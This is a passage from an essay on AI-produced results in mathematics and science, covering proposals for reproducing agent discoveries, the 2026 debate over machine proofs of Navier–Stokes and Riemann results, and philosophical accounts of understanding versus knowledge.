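For the calculation, authors should deposit the data, the code and the exact versions of the software. The final numbers should come from an ordinary script that runs without a language model, and somebody has to run it before publication. Two journals in Xu and Yang's sample required authors to share data and code. The *American Journal of Political Science*, which had outsiders check the files from 2015, had a reproducibility rate of 84 per cent after the reform. The rate was 73 per cent at the *American Political Science Review*, which began full checks later, though other differences between the journals may explain part of this gap. Reviewers should also have access to the code, which Dunbrack did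 not have.

When an agent makes a discovery, the authors should record the model's version, the instructions and settings, and every attempt, including the failures. A reader of the sleep study would then see that the agent had made 20 comparisons. She could apply a stricter threshold, such as accepting only a result that chance would produce once in 400 comparisons instead of once in 20. The agent should also repeat the whole search several times, and the authors should report how much the answers varied. A company that owns the model would have to keep that version available for some years or let an outside body run it. If it does neither, the authors should say that nobody can repeat the discovery, and rely on the other evidence.

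An agent that checks a study should not see the published results. The people running the check should also give it studies with planted mistakes or missing data, and publish how many of these problems it caught. They should test whether its errors resemble those of the model that did the research, since two products with different names may use closely related models.

To test the finding itself, somebody has to collect new data or use a method that does not share the original's weaknesses. Nobody can do this for every paper, but a journal or funder could choose papers at random. If a funder tested a random 100 of the 2,000 machine-made findings it had supported, and half failed, it could estimate that between 40 and 60 per cent of all 2,000 would fail. The authors must not know in advance which findings will be chosen.

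## Is knowledge without understanding enough?

Rerunning a script, repeating an experiment and compiling a proof can all help to show that a result is right, but they don't show why. In mathematics this hardly mattered until recently, because people could check a proof only by following it, and anyone who did usually had some idea why the theorem was true. According to Hindustan Times, convincing people and explaining to them were the same act for most of the history of mathematics.

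*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes logical proofs from intelligible ones. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, explain to one another and use again. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. Now a language model can write one in Lean, and people may then have to look for the ideas.

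School mathematics already shows the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One way to prove this is to check that it is true for n = 1, then use n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² to show that if it is true for one number, it is true for the next. Every step is easy to check, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Another proof builds a square from L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 tiles, each wrapped around the one before. Someone who has seen this can immediately work out that 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 is 32, because it is a 6-by-6 square with a 2-by-2 corner missing. A certificate from the proof checker Lean would establish the result equally well for either proof.

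### What mathematicians produce

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case for understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought counting theorems was a poor way to measure progress, and compared it to printing out the first 10,000 primes. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his alternative: "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston thought the quarrel over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and arose because people still wanted to understand it.

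He also described what happened after his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He proved a series of strong theorems in papers that outsiders found hard to absorb, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but people thought he was close to finishing the subject. Many correct results in a short time can therefore lead mathematicians to leave a field, even when a person produces them.

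Twenty-five Fields medallists made a similar argument on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) gives more of their reasoning. Famous open problems serve as landmarks because solving one usually involves finding a new method or concept. Mathematicians then discuss and simplify the solution until, sometimes decades later, students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies, which use these problems to measure their models, will label statements "true" or "false" too fast for this process to take place. They also argue that even a correct and original idea from a machine cannot come to life unless mathematicians develop it.

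Tao, one of the 25, had anticipated this in posts of 3 September, which *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises. He imagined a company running the whole search in private, so that the problem was technically solved but mathematics gained almost nothing.

James Maynard of the University of Oxford, another signatory, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He could not tell from it which parts were important, which were routine or how the ideas might apply elsewhere. But he thought it could help the field after some serious rewriting, so his complaint was about the exposition and might not last. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that this rewriting is the job of whoever publishes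 the proof. She says that anyone who proves a theorem owes other mathematicians an account of which steps are new and which are well known, and that the ideas will not enter the canon without it.

The Riemann proof also disappointed people because hardly anybody had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told The New York Times. In information theory, the answer to a question with even odds carries one bit of information. Confirming something that people already thought 99 per cent likely carries −log₂ 0.99, or about a seventieth of a bit. Tao had said in March, according to Understanding AI, that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł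 of New York University, who said that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". It also quotes Maynard, who said that the proof could be among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people properly understand it. Both may be right, since Radziwiłł was judging the code as released and Maynard was judging what people may learn from it.

### Digesting a proof

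Tao calls the work of turning a raw proof into something people understand digestion. On 20 November, Alpöge and his collaborators released three results, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them from most to least digested:

1. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy AI assistance, that solutions can break down in a finite time with no outside force. They wrote a proof that people can read.
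2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Tao found the strategy broadly clear. They use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. He thought the paper still needed proper writing.
3. The proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean. Tao expected its digestion to take some time, but pointed out that people could at least talk to a human author.

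All three came with Lean code, so this ranking is about how much people understand and not about which results a computer had checked.

A mathematician can sometimes explain much of a proof over the phone. In September, Buckmaster called Tao to explain an earlier proof about fluids with an outside force, and Tao (2026) then described the strategy in a few sentences. The proof starts from a solution and keeps adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower part of the flow amplifies each correction until it dominates, and then the next one begins. The corrections have almost no effect on the slower part. A specialist who hears this can start to guess where the difficulties are and whether the method would work for another equation.

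Klowden and Tao call this kind of account a causal narrative, and they think it also makes knowledge more secure. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but people are more likely to be able to repair a proof that has a clear strategy. Specialists trust the classification of finite simple groups for much the same reason.

Some machine proofs have turned out to be easy to understand. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page. The magazine adds that people have to understand a proof to shorten it, which is probably true of Radziwiłł's half page. But Claude drastically shortened the Riemann proof before anybody could explain either version, so a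 short proof is not necessarily one that people understand.

### Using a theorem before anybody understands it

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes, as it did when mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. In his view, a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret a machine's proof, as already happens with the longest human proofs.

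His history explains well what mathematicians have been willing to accept, but it is weaker on what satisfies them. Fifty years after the four-colour theorem was proved with a computer, some mathematicians are still looking for a proof that doesn't need one.

An unexplained theorem can still be useful immediately. The Miller–Rabin test for primes, for example, leaves a tiny chance of error because it relies on randomly chosen numbers. The computer scientist Eric Bach showed that if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis is true, every whole number n that is not prime fails the test for some number below 2(ln n)². People can then try every number up to that limit instead of choosing at random. For a 600-digit n there are at most about 3.8 million of them, which a computer could get through in hours. So if Alpöge's theorem is correct, a test that mathematicians don't accept as a proof can become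 one, and its users don't need to understand his argument. The practical gain is small, because there are already other ways to prove that a number is prime. But many papers in number theory assume some version of the hypothesis, and where his version is enough, mathematicians can now drop the assumption.

Some theorems may also have no explanation short enough for a person. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then determine whether a statement has a proof by checking every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements of arithmetic. So for any limit that a computer can calculate from a statement's length, some theorem has only longer proofs.

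This guarantees that some theorems have only enormous proofs, but not that anyone will ever care about one of them. New concepts can also make a proof much shorter. Alpöge thinks the Riemann Hypothesis "should be easy" and that the difficulty shows how badly mathematicians have set things up. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces his original note, in which he predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, probably at once. The code became more than 99 per cent shorter within five days. People can rarely show that a theorem has no short explanation, and usually know only that they haven't found one, as with the four-colour theorem so far.

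### A library of theorems nobody has read

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. One of the books contains a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (RH). In Calegari's view, Alpöge found that book and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari also wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and he tells his students that the goal is understanding.

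The image makes finding a proof sound easier than it is. If a page has 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, so nobody could find the right volume by browsing.

Now suppose a librarian threw out every book that Lean rejects. Everything left would be correct, but browsing would still be hopeless. The library would hold 81 billion billion correct sums of two ten-digit numbers, along with Thurston's printout of primes, so a visitor would have to arrive with a question. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians have replenished by forming new ones while struggling with the old. If machines settle the old ones without that struggle, the supply could run out.

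The library would be very useful to a visitor who already had a question. A number theorist could ask whether a lemma was true before spending a year on it, and drop it if it was false. She would have knowledge without understanding, but she could use that knowledge to decide what to try to understand next. However, a generation brought up on the library might stop having questions of its own. Collas argues that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, and that this choice makes a field more than a collection of results. He admits that nothing known rules out a machine that could make it. He says somebody would still have to recognise a good choice, but he does not show that only a person could.

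### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy knows why the house burned down, but he does not understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Stephen Grimm defends the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. On this view, the boy lacks only the knowledge of how the fire depended on the wiring.

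Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is different from knowledge, because people can gain understanding by luck. He imagines someone who reads an accurate book about the Comanche people's dominance of the southern plains, but could easily have picked up an inaccurate one. She can answer every question about the subject and sees how the facts fit together. Kvanvig says that she understands it but was too lucky to count as knowing it. Pritchard agrees when the luck lies only in her surroundings, as when she happens to choose the one good book on a shelf of bad ones, but not if the book's author had made everything up and happened to be right.

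Catherine Elgin goes further and denies that understanding has to consist of truths. Physicists understand gases with the help of an "ideal gas", whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but for many purposes the differences from real gases do not matter.

These views lead to different verdicts on a reader who gets an explanation from a machine. Kvanvig can say that she understands the theorem if the explanation is right and she grasps it, even if the machine is often wrong. Grimm would want her to know that the explanation is right, so she might also need a certificate. Elgin could allow a simplified account with some wrong details, as long as the errors don't matter for the reader's purpose. De Toffoli and Duede want both correctness and intelligibility, since ideas without a complete proof can also slow people down. They cite Arthur Jaffe and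 Frank Quinn's 1993 complaint that one of Thurston's own theorems had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" because he had published great insights with incomplete proofs.

Grimm's view fits the boy and the fire best, since a few more facts about electricity would give him what he lacks. It fits mathematics less well. A reader can know every line of the inductive proof about odd numbers, and know that together they establish the result, but still miss what the tiles make obvious. Grimm could reply that she doesn't yet know how the result depends on the shape of a square. But then knowing this means seeing a connection, and another person can't give her that knowledge just by stating it.

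### Opaque models of the world

Outside mathematics, people seldom have anything as good as a certificate. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that when scientists learn little from an opaque model, the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a shortage of independent evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan returns to two of her examples. One neural network distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, and did better than dermatologists on new images. Another classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and the researchers offered its results as support for a theory about hormones. The two teams used roughly the same method, and the networks are about equally opaque. But doctors already have good evidence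 linking a mole's appearance to cancer, whereas any link between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan concludes that the melanoma network can provide much more understanding. She adds that a false result about faces could do great harm, so people should demand more evidence before accepting it.

Sullivan's comparison shows that opacity cannot explain the difference, since both cases are about equally opaque. It is less clear that the melanoma network gives anybody much understanding. When it flags a mole, a dermatologist learns that something in the picture matters, but until somebody finds out what, most of the dermatologist's understanding comes from earlier medical research. Sullivan concedes part of this in the later paper. Before researchers can test a pattern against the world, they have to extract it from the network, and they need some assurance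 that the network uses it. So they cannot reduce link uncertainty very far without also dealing with some of the opacity.

Her argument is about models of the world, and it would not explain what is missing in mathematics. Lean leaves very little doubt that Alpöge's code proves the theorem, and anyone can read every line. But people still don't understand the proof, because it is difficult and not because the evidence for it is weak.

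### Explanations from machines

Machines might supply the understanding too. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein has set out the core of the Riemann proof in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple version that number theorists often use, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 must be zero. Two accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, link the steps to the computer-checked proof. AI did a large share of the work on both, and nobody had fully reviewed either by 1 December.

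Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. If a machine can write these explanations too, the medallists' goal is no argument against machines, because people need to understand the mathematics but a good explanation of it can come from any source.

But an explanation can be satisfying and false. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside, then one, two, three, four and five points divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A model might generate the explanation that each new point doubles the number of regions because its lines cut every region in two. This explanation is short and memorable, and it fits all five cases, but six points give 31 regions instead of 32.

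People often overestimate how much they have understood from an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. A machine's fluent explanation of a theorem could give readers the same false confidence, and asking them whether they understood the theorem would not reveal the problem.

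A better test is to use the explanation on something it was not written for, as the sixth point does for the doubling rule. In mathematics, Lean can check the results. If a certain step in the Riemann proof is supposed to be essential, someone can see whether the proof works without it. If the method is supposed to extend to a related function, someone can try it there. For a network that diagnoses melanoma, researchers can alter only the feature that supposedly matters and see whether the diagnosis changes. That would test the explanation of the network, but they would need evidence from patients to test the explanation of the disease.

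### Who builds on the result

Later work will show whether a proof has been understood, by people or by machines, if it applies an idea from inside the proof to another problem. A paper that merely assumes the Riemann Hypothesis is true shows only that its author trusts the certificate.

The first example may already exist. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of some other number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check found that the code compiles and relies on only the three outside assumptions the company had disclosed. People still have to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems they came from. If the result holds up, it will show that the method can be extended, but it will not yet show that a person understands the method.

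Mathematicians could run an experiment to separate people's understanding from machines'. One group of specialists would get only the statement of a theorem and its certificate, and another would also get a machine's explanation. Both groups would then predict which of 20 related statements are true and try to prove some of them without AI. Lean could check the proofs, and the organisers would need to know in advance which statements are true. If the second group did no better, the explanation would have failed, even if its readers liked it.

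The larger disagreement will take years to settle. The medallists' claim that machine ideas need mathematicians to bring them to life would be hard to defend if machines kept extending Alpöge's method and choosing fruitful new problems for it while nobody could explain why it worked. Nguyen's confidence would look misplaced if number theorists were constantly citing the theorem ten years from now but no person had used its method to prove anything new.
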